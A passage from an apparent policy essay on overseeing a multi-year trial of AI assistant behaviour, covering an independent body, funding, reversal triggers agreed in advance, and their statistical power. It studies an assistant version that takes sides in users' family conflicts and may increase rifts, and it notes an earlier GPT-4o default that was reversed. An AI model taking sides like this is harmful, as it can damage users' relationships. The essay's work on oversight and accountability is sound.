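An independent body should therefore hold the list of who is in which group, conduct the surveys and publish the analysis whatever the result. The developer would keep the conversations, so neither organization would have both the conversations and the family histories. This separation protects the participants as well as the result.

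No such body exists for AI assistants. ECRI's role with the FDA is the nearest model, but it covers medical devices, and hospitals take part voluntarily. Stein and Dunlop want regulators to make AI companies give access to outside assessors and vetted researchers, and report that companies have declined to commit to voluntarily sharing information with public bodies. Funding is also a problem, because the survey payments for this one trial would have used up nearly all of the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget, which Gailmard and colleagues put at $10 million. A levy on large developers could pay for such work, provided the developers couldn't choose who received the money.

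### Agreeing beforehand when to reverse

Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, tells hospitals to settle, before they start using an AI device, who has the authority to take it offline. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) lists three decisions: overriding the device on the spot, suspending it across a unit, and judging that it is safe to bring back. Overriding on the spot hardly matters for a slow harm, but someone still has to make the other two decisions.

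The developer and the independent body could agree on responses like these before the trial begins.

| Result after five years | Response |
|---|---|
| Significantly more rifts with the side-taking version | The developer moves the holdback group to the balanced version and promises not to bring the old behaviour back |
| Significantly more rifts with the balanced version | The developer restores the old behaviour for everyone and looks for the reason |
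| No significant difference | The developer may choose, and the body publishes how large an effect the trial has ruled out |

The wording of the trigger strongly affects how often a real rise is caught. If a developer agrees to act only when the measured rise is at least half a point, it will miss a true rise of exactly half a point about half the time. A rule that acts on any statistically significant rise would catch it about 80% of the time. That rule would also give a false alarm in about one in forty trials of a harmless norm, which seems acceptable when the response is to change a default. If a trial of this size found no difference, it could rule out a rise of more than about 0.35 points.

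Developers can reverse a default, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, but none appears to have promised to do so over a harm that takes years to measure. By the time this trial produced results, the managers who agreed to it might have left, and users might have grown fond of the answers. A regulator could make such a promise a binding condition of releasing the new behaviour. To be able to keep the promise, the developer would also have to maintain both forms of the assistant until the results are in.
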